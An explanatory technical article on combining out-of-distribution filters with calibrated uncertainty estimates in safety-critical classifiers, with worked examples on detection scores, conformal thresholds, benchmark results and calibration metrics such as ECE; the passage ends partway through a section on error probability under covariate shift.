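# Pairing an out-of-distribution filter with calibrated uncertainty in safety-critical machine learning

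## What are the two layers, and which inputs is each meant to catch?

A machine-learning classifier's measured accuracy holds for inputs that resemble its training data. In use, it will also receive inputs that don't, and an ordinary classifier gives those one of its known labels too. In medicine, aviation or driving, a confident wrong label can hurt someone. One safeguard is to run two checks in series. First, a filter computes an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which measures how unusual an input looks compared with the training data, and rejects the input if the score crosses a fixed threshold. An uncertainty layer then estimates how likely the model's prediction is to be wrong on each remaining input, and withholds the prediction if that likelihood is above a set level. When either layer rejects an input, the system uses a fallback, such as having a radiologist read the scan, stopping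 the vehicle safely, or switching to a simpler controller.

A classifier that finds lung conditions in frontal chest X-rays might receive a photograph of a cat, a scan from a newly installed machine, a scan showing a disease absent from the training data, or an ordinary scan so ambiguous that two radiologists would disagree about it. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested a similar mix of inputs in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*. Their training images showed ten lung conditions, and they compared these with unrelated pictures, chest X-rays taken from the wrong angle or of children, and scans of four conditions they had held back.

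The filter should reject the cat image. Without a filter, the classifier may well label the cat with a lung condition, because it has no other labels to choose from. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022), a study of the chest X-ray classifier CheXnet, describes a more plausible error, in which an X-ray of a knee is labelled as lung disease. Inputs like these are the easy case, and many of the detectors that Cao and colleagues tried handled unrelated images adequately.

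The scan from the new machine shows familiar anatomy and diseases, but with different contrast and noise. Its OOD score will probably be somewhat raised, and whether it passes the filter depends on the developer's threshold. If it passes, the uncertainty layer can give a meaningful estimate, because the correct label is one of the classes the model was trained on. That estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, predictions made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model that is calibrated on the old machine's scans may not be calibrated on the new one's.

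The unknown disease is the hardest input to catch, because it appears in a good-quality chest X-ray that gives the filter little to detect, and none of the classifier's labels is correct. In the chest X-ray tests of Cao and colleagues, no detector did significantly better than chance on the held-back conditions across all repeated trials. Those detectors are old now, but *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) still found only marginal benefit from OOD scores on everyday images this close to the training data. The uncertainty layer helps if the classifier is unsure which of its known labels applies, but it may give one of them high confidence instead. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, shows a model trained on handwritten digits that had very low uncertainty for some pictures of clothing.

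Only the uncertainty layer is meant to catch the ambiguous scan. The scan resembles thousands of training images, so the filter should let it through. The classifier then assigns similar probabilities to two conditions, perhaps 55% and 45%, so the uncertainty layer withholds the prediction.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. By this definition, the ambiguous scan is ID and the other three inputs are OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a widely used set of image benchmarks, reports finding no formal definition in earlier work and proposes one, under which a distribution is OOD if practically all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. Pictures of cars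 meet this condition when the training data are labelled pictures of animals. The condition is strict enough that two hospitals whose scans mostly overlap would fail it, although their distributions differ in the everyday sense.

The new machine causes covariate shift, a change in how inputs look while the known labels still apply. In symbols, the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes, while *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The unknown disease causes semantic shift, a change in content that introduces classes the model has no label for.

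Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count such inputs as in-distribution because a blurry dog is still a dog, so a detector that rejects it is wrong. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, a medical counterpart to those benchmarks, keep the label "covariate-shifted ID" but want detectors to flag these inputs. They argue that medical training data are scarce, so a classifier may well fail on an unfamiliar scanner, and a warning can be worth more than another attempt to make the classifier robust. Both positions make sense for the systems their proponents have in mind. The choice between them depends on whether the classifier still works on the shifted inputs, which has to be measured.

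Safety engineers draw a further boundary, the operational design domain: the written conditions under which a system is supposed to operate. It does not coincide with the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign, with only a few images in the training set, lies inside the domain and may still be OOD for the model. A car can therefore obey every condition in its documentation and meet an input that its filter ought to reject. (Their review also uses "filter" in another sense, for any detector built into the model itself.)

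### Near and far

Far-OOD inputs, such as the cat, differ grossly from the training data, while near-OOD inputs, such as the unknown disease, closely resemble it. There is no agreed boundary between the two, and researchers most commonly set one by convention for each data set. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and bird, Zhang and colleagues list CIFAR-100 as near-OOD because it also contains photographs of specific objects, but in other classes. They list MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as far-OOD, along with sets of house numbers, textures and scenes, because these differ from CIFAR-10 in meaning and in low-level image statistics. Their other near-OOD set is Tiny ImageNet, from which they removed 1,203 images that overlapped with CIFAR.

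The convention doesn't work well on ImageNet, whose thousand classes cover so much that hardly anything is semantically distant from all of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet OOD data sets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them, which makes near-OOD harder by construction. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows both the convention and this sorting.

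A second approach measures the distance. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) pass every image through CLIP, a network that places images and text in one shared space. They compute four distances between the training set and each candidate OOD set. Two compare the sets as a whole; one of these, the Fréchet distance, combines the difference between the sets' averages with the difference in their spread. The other two use classes, measuring how close an image is to the nearest class average or to a text description of a class. A clustering algorithm then sorts the data sets into near, mid and far.

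When the training set is CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 comes out near, as it is by convention, but house numbers, conventionally far, land in the middle group. When the training set is Tiny ImageNet, house numbers become far, while scenes and textures move from far to mid. So how far out-of-distribution a data set is depends on the training set. The ordering held up well when Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier swapped in other versions of CLIP. However, they chose both the number of groups and CLIP itself, which may measure similarity differently from the classifier.

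*Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) sorts pairs of data sets by the logarithm of the average probability with which a group of classifiers assigns OOD images to each known class. It sets the cut-off at 6.5 and puts pairs that straddle it in a mixed category.

Other papers use the same words for different things:

- *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near-OOD as semantic shift alone and far-OOD as semantic shift plus an obvious change of style. Pictures of clothing therefore count as near to handwritten digits, because the backgrounds match.
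- In *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), near-OOD means a training-like input with noise, pixelation or a slight change of texture, which Zhang and colleagues would call in-distribution.
- For tables of patient data, *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) splits one data set by age or sex to get near-OOD and takes a different data set as far-OOD.

Gutbrod and colleagues had to use their judgement to decide which data sets were covariate-shifted ID and which were near-OOD. Their classifier separates healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's disease in one type of MRI scan. They classed a second type of MRI scan as covariate-shifted ID. They classed CT scans of the same group of patients as near-OOD, even though the same two labels apply, because CT shows the shrinkage of brain tissue less clearly and they expected the classifier to become unreliable. A report that a method "works on near-OOD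 inputs" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which data sets were used.

### The acceptance rule, with numbers

Write *u*(*x*) for the OOD score of an input, higher for stranger inputs, and *c*(*x*) for the confidence score, higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. The usual *c*(*x*) is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability the classifier gives its top class. *u*(*x*) may come from the classifier's outputs or from its internal features. With thresholds λ and τ, the rule is:

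**accept *x* only if *u*(*x*) < λ and *c*(*x*) ≥ τ**

Li and colleagues use this rule, except that a high OOD score in their version means a familiar input. An input must pass both tests, so adding the uncertainty layer after an existing filter can only reduce the number of inputs accepted, including good ones. This rule is the starting point, though there are better ways to combine the scores.

Suppose 1,000 ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs with no correct label arrive. These counts are invented:

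| | ID, prediction right | ID, prediction wrong | OOD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter rejects | 45 | 5 | 70 | 120 |
| Uncertainty layer withholds | 55 | 45 | 10 | 110 |
| System gives a prediction | 830 | 20 | 20 | 870 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 100 | 1,100 |

Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system gives a prediction, here 870 of 1,100, or 79%. (Li and colleagues count only ID inputs, which would make it 85%.) Selective risk is the error rate among those predictions. Any label for an unknown disease is wrong, so the 20 accepted OOD inputs count as errors along with the 20 ordinary mistakes, and the selective risk is 40 of 870, or 4.6%. It would be 95 of 980, or 9.7%, with the filter alone, and 170 of 1,100, or 15.5%, with no checks. Using both layers instead of no checks also withholds 100 correct predictions.

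The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the system rejects, which is 5% for the filter and 15% for the pair. The miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts, which is 30% for the filter and 20% for the pair. The 15% makes the uncertainty layer look slightly worse than it is, because 45 of the 100 ID predictions it withheld were wrong. Published papers often report a "false positive rate" instead, which can mean either rate. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, use it to mean the false-alarm rate. Gutbrod and colleagues fix the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, so the false positive rate they report must be a miss rate.

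Selective risk depends heavily on how many OOD inputs arrive. If there were 1,000 instead of 100, the same thresholds would let about 200 through, and the selective risk would rise to 220 of 1,050, or 21%, even though the false-alarm and miss rates had not changed. A benchmark can measure those two rates but not the mix of inputs in a particular hospital.

AUROC needs no threshold, so it cannot be read from the table. It is the probability that a score ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two OOD inputs score 5 and 9 and three ID inputs score 2, 4 and 6, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not measure how many alarms an operator should expect.

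### Two sources of doubt, two research communities

The ambiguous scan and the unknown disease both create uncertainty, but they need different remedies. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes data (aleatoric) uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and which more data cannot remove, from model (epistemic) uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. For example, ruler measurements of a table vary slightly however often one repeats them, whereas a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat gets better at recognizing cats when given more examples of them. Similarly, more training scans will not settle the ambiguous X-ray, but labeled scans of the new disease would make that disease an ordinary input. One cannot tell from a single confidence score such as MSP which kind of uncertainty lowered it.

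The two layers come from separate lines of research, which Narasimhan and colleagues call "disjoint". Selective classification, or prediction with a reject option, lets the system reject a fixed share of inputs and minimises the errors among the rest. It assumes that every input is ID, so it targets the 20 accepted mistakes in the table above and leaves out the OOD column. OOD detection fixes the false-alarm rate and minimises the miss rate. It targets the 20 accepted OOD inputs and does not check whether the ID predictions it lets through are right. Both fields have the same baseline, which rejects an input when its top-class probability falls below a constant. This is called Chow's rule in selective classification and the MSP baseline in OOD detection.

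Li and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-100 twice, once normally and once with CutMix, a technique that pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix version was better at detecting MNIST digits as OOD but worse at giving low confidence to its own mistakes on CIFAR-100. The choice between the two networks would therefore depend on whether the benchmark measured OOD detection or selective classification.

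## How does the filter decide that an input is too far away?

To apply the acceptance rule, developers must choose how to compute the OOD score *u*(*x*) and where to set the threshold λ. They can compute the score from the classifier's internal features, from its outputs, from a separate generative model, or from simple image properties such as brightness. They can set the threshold without OOD examples, which is useful because nobody can collect examples of everything a system might encounter.

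An image classifier turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, *z*. Most filters take *z* from the last layer before the output. The classifier then converts *z* into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A filter that only reads these numbers works on an already trained classifier and doesn't change the classifier's accuracy.

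### Distance in feature space

Images of the same class tend to have similar feature vectors, so a vector far from all the training vectors is suspicious. The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of vectors. The developer computes the average vector μⱼ of each class *j*, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, in units of that variation:

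***u*(*x*) = minⱼ (*z* − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μⱼ)**

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 1, and there is one class, centred on zero. The vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the centre by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis scores are 1 and 9, because a value of 3 is unremarkable for the first feature and rare for the second.

Real classes may not form bell-shaped clouds. The *k*-nearest-neighbour score drops that assumption and uses the distance from *z* to the *k*-th closest training vector, written *z*₍ₖ₎:

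***u*(*x*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖**

A larger *k* makes the score less sensitive to a few odd training images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tried values from 50 to 1,000 in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. This score requires the system to store the training vectors and search them for every new input, whereas the Mahalanobis score needs only the averages and one matrix.

Neither distance has a natural scale, so a score of 9 can only be interpreted by comparing it with the scores of ordinary inputs. *STOOD-X Methodology* (Luengo and Herrera, 2025) therefore applies a Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups of numbers by their ranks, to nearest-neighbour distances. The test produces a probability without assuming that the features follow a particular distribution.

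A related score, Residual, measures how far a new feature vector extends along directions in which the training features hardly vary. ViM combines this residual with the energy score described next.

### Energy from the logits

Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, so MSP cannot reflect it. The energy score keeps it. If *f*ⱼ(*x*) is the logit for class *j*, then:

***u*(*x*) = −log Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ(*x*))**

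Here Σⱼ means a sum over the classes. A classifier with two classes might give one image logits of 10 and 5 and another image logits of 5 and 0. Both images get an MSP of 99.3%, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. Their energies are about −10 and −5, so the energy score ranks the second image as less familiar. This helps if unfamiliar images produce low logits for every class.

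Sharp edges and noise in an unfamiliar image can cause large activations in a network's middle layers, even if the image doesn't resemble any class. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Halt the Hallucination* that if the logits grow in proportion to the length of the feature vector, the energy falls as that length rises. An energy score computed from the middle layers can then be lower for an image full of noise than for a genuine training image, which makes the noisy image look more normal.

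### Generative models, and why likelihood misleads

A filter can use a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training images without labels, to estimate the probability density *p*(*x*) and reject inputs where the density is low. However, deep generative models have often assigned higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones.

A filter that rejects low-density inputs can fail partly because density is not the same as probability. The probability of landing in a region is the density multiplied by the region's volume, and in high dimensions the volumes differ enormously. For example, a standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, has its highest density at the centre. But the squared distance of a random sample from the centre averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78, so practically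 every sample falls in a thin shell far from the centre. The log-density at the centre is 1,536 higher than in that shell, so the filter would accept the centre as the most normal point, although a sample would practically never land there. Among photographs, a featureless grey image can likewise have a high density but practically never occur.

A typicality test tries to repair this by rejecting likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. If *H* is the average of −log *p*(*x*) over the training data, the score is:

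***u*(*x*) = |−log *p*(*x*) − *H*|**

The log-density of ordinary samples in the example has a standard deviation of about 39, so the centre's log-density is about 39 standard deviations from the average. But the test still reduces each input to one number. A point with one coordinate of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else passes because its likelihood is almost exactly average, although no real sample looks like that.

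Goodness-of-fit tests also check whether other statistics follow the distribution they should. In this example, a histogram of the 3,072 coordinates should form a bell curve, but one large value among zeros does not. Density-of-states estimation, one such method, computes several statistics from a generative model, learns how each is distributed over the training images, and flags rare values.

These repairs have helped only moderately. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared detectors on twelve pairings of four sets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and celebrity faces. The average AUROC was 0.58 for raw likelihood, 0.70 for the typicality test and 0.69 for density of states. The paper lists raw likelihood with the diffusion-based methods and the other two separately, so part of the gap may come from the underlying models. With CIFAR-10 as the training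 set, the typicality test scored 0.56 against CIFAR-100 and 0.47 against faces, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The filter can also use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It adds noise to an input, uses the model to remove it, and takes the reconstruction error as the score. This assumes that a model trained on ID images will reconstruct those best. Javid and colleagues show mathematically why this can fail. The average error on OOD inputs minus the average error on ID inputs is the sum of two terms. One measures the mismatch between the two distributions and can never be negative. The other measures how much harder the OOD images inherently are to denoise, and it is negative when they are easier. If they are easy enough, their average error is lower than that of the ID images.

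Reconstruction error can miss out-of-distribution (OOD) data that lie, for example, on the plane halfway between two parallel sheets of in-distribution data. Under heavy noise, the model cannot determine which sheet an input came from, so it outputs a point halfway between them, which is the correct reconstruction for the OOD data. The model's uncertainty about the two sheets can still be detected from how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input. DUO measures this kind of sensitivity inside the network and adds it to the reconstruction error. Its average AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the best earlier detector. When trained on CIFAR-100, however, it reached only 0.66 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and 0.54 with faces.

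### Brightness, edges and other simple properties

A filter can detect some anomalies without a learned model. For example, it can catch a black frame from a disconnected camera by measuring how many standard deviations the frame's average brightness lies from the training average. Measuring edge content takes almost as little computation. The Laplacian operator multiplies each pixel's value by four and subtracts the values of its four neighbours. In a flat patch where every pixel has the value 100, the result is 0, but if one of those pixels is dead and has the value 0, the result at that pixel is −400. Averaging the absolute values over an image gives a score that is high for noise and low for blur or blank areas.

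Gutbrod and colleagues point to earlier findings that, in medical imaging, simple checks on the distribution of pixel intensities can match methods that use a network's deeper layers. This is probably because many medical test sets differ from the training data in scanner, staining or contrast. Such a filter could miss an unknown disease on a familiar scanner, because the disease may leave brightness and edge content almost unchanged.

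### Setting the threshold from ID data alone

Conformal prediction gives a simple way to set the threshold. The developer sets aside *n* ID inputs that were not used in training, computes their OOD scores, and sorts them from lowest to highest. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold λ is the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 999 calibration scores and a target of 1%, the position is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If a new ID input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The argument holds for any score, even a poor one, and for any distribution of the data. A 1% target requires at least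 99 calibration inputs, because with fewer, no observed score is high enough to serve as the threshold.

The same calculation can produce a conformal p-value for each input:

***p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as *u*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)**

If nine of the 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's, the p-value is 10/1,000, and the filter rejects the input at the 1% level. P-values put different kinds of scores, such as distances and energies, on one scale. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) developed much of the theory for using them this way.

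The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the rate for any one set may be higher. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) demonstrated this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* with about 530,000 spare images of house numbers. They made 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images, aimed for a 10% false-alarm rate with each, and measured the actual rate on the rest. The rates scattered around 10%, following the Beta distribution that theory predicts. The same theory predicts that, with 999 calibration inputs and a 1% target, the true rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets, and above 1% for nearly half of all sets.

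A developer who has to satisfy a regulator may want more assurance than an average false-alarm rate provides. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses a search to find a stricter p-value cut-off that keeps the false-alarm rate below the target with a chosen probability. In the running example, raising the threshold from the 990th to the 994th smallest score gives at least 90% confidence that the true rate is no more than 1%. The higher threshold also lets more OOD inputs through.

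None of this limits the miss rate. The calibration data contain no OOD inputs, so they give no information about where OOD scores will fall. A filter that ignored the image and used a random number as its score would still satisfy the 1% guarantee, but it would accept 99% of OOD inputs. The miss rate depends on how good the score is and on which anomalies occur. It can be measured on test anomalies, but the result applies only to similar anomalies.

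The guarantee on false alarms also lapses if the ID data change. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the old calibration scores are no longer exchangeable with the new ones, and the false-alarm rate could take any value. In robotics, consecutive moments in a task depend on each other, so they can't be treated as exchangeable either. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, calibrated a filter for a robot arm whose tasks included the block-stacking game Jenga. Their score is the disagreement among several networks that predict what will happen next. They calibrated on whole recorded runs, treating each run as one exchangeable unit, and used only ID runs because true OOD labels were unavailable. Their guarantee therefore covers only how reliably the filter recognizes familiar situations, and the evidence that it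 catches unfamiliar ones comes from experiments.

### Using several detectors at once

Each score misses some anomalies, so a developer may run several and accept an input only if it passes all of them. This catches more anomalies but can also raise more false alarms. Three detectors that each reject 5% of ID inputs will together reject 5% if they always reject the same ones, 14.3% (1 − 0.95³) if their errors are independent, and at worst 15%, if no two ever reject the same ID input.

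Ali (2026), in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, used such a triple filter on tabular income and credit data. The system searched for changes that would reverse an unfavourable decision, and the filter discarded implausible suggestions. Each detector had its own 5% conformal threshold, and Ali notes that this gives no joint guarantee for the three. On the credit data, the share of cases in which the search found an acceptable suggestion fell from 92% to 32% with all three detectors on. Many of the lost suggestions were probably implausible, so the 60-point drop is not a false-alarm rate, but it suggests how restrictive it can be to require all three detectors to agree.

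There are several ways to keep the total under control:

- Divide the allowance. For a total of 1% across three detectors, each may use a third of a percent. With 999 calibration inputs, each threshold becomes the 997th smallest score, and the total is at most 0.9%.
- Combine the scores into one number before calibrating, and set a single threshold on the result. The usual guarantee then applies, provided that the developer fixed the formula without looking at the calibration data.
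- Combine the p-values with a multiple-testing procedure. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) adapts one called Benjamini–Hochberg, which holds the smallest p-value to the strictest limit and larger ones to looser limits. Its bound on false alarms holds with high probability for the particular calibration set in use.

A developer could also reject an input only when every detector flags it. This lowers the false-alarm rate, but an anomaly gets through if even one detector misses it.

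### Rejecting cheap-to-spot anomalies early

Running a large network on an image of pure static wastes computing power. Peng and colleagues designed Cascaded Early Rejection to stop such inputs partway through. It places gates at successive depths of the classifier, and an image reaches the final layers only if it passes each gate.

The first gate sits after the network's first block of layers. It applies the Laplacian to each channel of that block's output, averages the absolute response over the image, and takes the logarithm. It then averages the resulting values for the *K* channels with the strongest responses, because an anomaly may show up in only a few channels and averaging over all of them would hide it. The gate passes the image if the result lies within a range set from in-distribution images.

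A later gate looks for unfamiliar content. It uses a version of the energy score that ignores the length of the feature vector, to avoid the problem with noisy images described above. For each class, the gate computes the angle θⱼ between the image's vector and a prototype vector for the class, and a constant κⱼ that adjusts for how widely the class is spread:

***u*(*x*) = −log Σⱼ exp(κⱼ cos θⱼ)**

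Peng and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and tested their cascade on six other image sets, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its average miss rate was 22.8%, compared with 33.6% for PALM, the best existing detector they tried. The largest gain was on handwritten digits, where the miss rate fell from 34.5% to 0.05%. On photographs of places, the cascade missed 70.6%, slightly more than PALM. When they trained on CIFAR-10 instead, the cascade's average miss rate was 12.9%, no better than the 12.5% of a nearest-neighbour detector.

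The cascade did especially well on simulated faults. It missed 3.3% of CIFAR-100 images with dead pixels and stripes, compared with 25.6% for PALM, and 28.3% of images damaged in transmission, compared with 61.3% for PALM. These images still show known classes, so the cascade was detecting covariate shift. The tests did not include a conventional near-OOD set such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where edge content probably wouldn't help much.

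Adding the cascade to existing detectors cut average computation by 18% to 32%. The savings come from images that the gates reject, because an ordinary image has to pass through every gate and then the rest of the network. A system that rarely receives anomalies would therefore save much less. The first gate, which needs little computation, stopped over 60% of one set of scene photographs but let through nearly all the digits, which the next gate stopped.

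### How well filters separate near and far inputs

Recent benchmarks on everyday photographs show a large gap in detection performance between near and far inputs. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a CLIP-based detector that uses "negative" texts, which describe things outside the known classes. In the medical benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues, ViM performed best of 24 detectors, excluding one whose results they call potentially misleading. The table gives AUROC for both detectors, with the CLIP-based detector's miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate in brackets. The natural-image rows show individual test sets, and the medical rows show averages.

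| Training data | Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP-based | 0.92 on CIFAR-100 (37%) | 1.00 on digits (0%) |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP-based | 0.84 on CIFAR-10 (60%) | 1.00 on digits (0.01%) |
| ImageNet | CLIP-based | 0.84 on NINCO, a set of other object classes (61%) | 0.97 on textures (18%) |
| Tissue slides | ViM | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Frames from gallbladder surgery | ViM | 0.81 | 0.55 |
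| Brain MRI scans | ViM | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Even with an AUROC of 0.84, the filter would accept about six in ten near-OOD images at this threshold. On the medical near-OOD sets, ViM's miss rate averaged 49%.

The surgery row shows the opposite pattern. Its far-OOD images show bowel polyps and eye operations, which any person would recognise as wrong, but the detector did little better than guessing. The classifier had to name the surgical instrument in view, and one of its classes was "no instrument". It gave that class higher scores on the polyp images than on genuine training-type frames. Similarly, among images it labelled as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% for ID frames and 94% for frames from robotic surgery. So "far" describes how different the images look to people, and a filter built on the classifier's features may not detect that difference.

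Gutbrod and colleagues' top-ranked detector computes Mahalanobis distances at many layers and takes their weighted average. It reached an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.96, but it learned its weights from validation data that included OOD examples, which a real deployment would not have for unknown anomalies. The detector also relied heavily on covariate shift. It separated tissue slides almost perfectly when the species, scanner and institution all differed from the training data, but did far worse when only the cell type differed. In a hospital, it might therefore flag slides from a new scanner but miss a new disease.

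The ranking of detectors also changes between domains. Feature-based scores tended to do better on medical images, where MSP averaged 0.53 and energy 0.49 on near-OOD inputs. The pattern is closer to the reverse on ImageNet. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports average far-OOD AUROCs of 0.89 for energy, 0.85 for MSP and 0.74 for the single-layer Mahalanobis score, which did well on textures (0.90) and poorly on photographs of plants and animals (0.64). A change that improves far-OOD detection can also worsen near-OOD detection. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a score that combines MSP with class averages beat plain MSP on far-OOD sets but consistently lost to it on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set.

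The way the classifier was trained also affects how well a detector works. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The type of OOD input explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and near-OOD inputs were the hardest to detect. The combination of recipe and detector explained another 21%, much more than either did alone. Recipes that raised accuracy above the standard level tended to make detection slightly worse. Several leading detectors performed best with the standard recipe, which was probably the one they were developed on, so Krumpl and colleagues recommend distance-based or statistical scores for classifiers trained in other ways.

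A developer therefore has to choose a detector that suits the classifier, ideally without relying on a handful of known anomalies. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose to predict a shortlist of good detectors from the geometry of the classifier's features, such as how tightly each class clusters. They learned the relationship on one type of convolutional network and applied it to another. The shortlist closed 51% of the gap between always using the best single detector and making the ideal choice on near-OOD inputs, and 84% on far-OOD inputs. They tested only small and medium-sized image sets, and even the ideal choice may be a weak detector on near-OOD inputs.

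## What can calibrated uncertainty say about a near-OOD input?

Filters let many near-OOD inputs through, so the uncertainty layer has to handle them. Suppose a scan from a new machine and a scan of an unknown disease both pass the filter, and each gets a confidence of 80%. A developer can check whether that figure is accurate for the scan from the new machine. But the classifier has no correct label for the unknown disease, so the chance of a correct prediction there is zero.

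### From raw scores to calibrated confidence

Most uncertainty layers start from MSP. A network's MSP often differs from its accuracy, so developers correct it after training, using held-out ID inputs with known labels. Temperature scaling, the commonest correction, divides every logit by one number *T* before the softmax:

***c*(*x*) = maxⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ(*x*)/*T*) / Σₖ exp(*f*ₖ(*x*)/*T*)**

With logits of 4 and 2, the confidence is 88% at *T* = 1 and 73% at *T* = 2. The developer picks the *T* that makes the true labels of the held-out inputs most probable. The predicted class never changes. In a two-class problem, the order of the inputs from least to most confident doesn't change either, so a system that withholds its least confident 10% of predictions withholds the same ones at any *T*. Temperature scaling then affects only the confidence values, and therefore which predictions pass a fixed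 threshold such as 80%.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a function from confidence to accuracy that never falls as confidence rises. Suppose three equally sized groups of held-out predictions have confidences of 70%, 80% and 90%, and accuracies of 60%, 75% and 71%. Accuracy falls between the last two groups, so the method pools them and assigns 73% to both. It may fit noise when there are few held-out inputs.

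A deep ensemble replaces a single model with several versions of the same network, each trained from different random starting weights, and averages their probabilities. If the versions disagree about an unfamiliar input, the averaged confidence falls.

### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If bin *b* holds *n*_b of the *n* predictions, then:

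**ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *n*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|**

Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 60% | 110 | 55% | 0.05 |
| Middle | 300 | 80% | 210 | 70% | 0.10 |
| High | 500 | 95% | 460 | 92% | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.055, so confidence differs from accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on average.

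A low ECE doesn't make a confidence score useful. A classifier for two equally common conditions could ignore the scan and always answer 50%. It would be right half the time and have an ECE of zero, but the uncertainty layer could not use its scores to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a reason to report the Brier score as well. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, so it also penalizes uninformative answers.

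### When a correct label exists, and when none does

Under covariate shift, *p*(*y*|*x*) stays the same, so the chance that a given classifier is wrong about a particular input *x* doesn't depend on how often such inputs arrive. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to define uncertainty as the probability of error at *x*. A hospital could check such a probability by collecting 500 scans from the new machine on which the classifier was about 80% confident, asking radiologists to label them, and seeing whether about 400 of the predictions were right.

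The error probability is well defined under covariate shift, but it may be hard to estimate. Kotelevskii and colleagues split it into two parts. One is the error that even an ideal classifier would make because the classes overlap. The other is the extra error from having learned *p*(*y*|*x*) imperfectly, and for their estimator its typical size is proportional to:

**√( *p*(*y*|*x*) (1 − *p*(*y*|*x*)) / (*N* *p*(*x*)) )**

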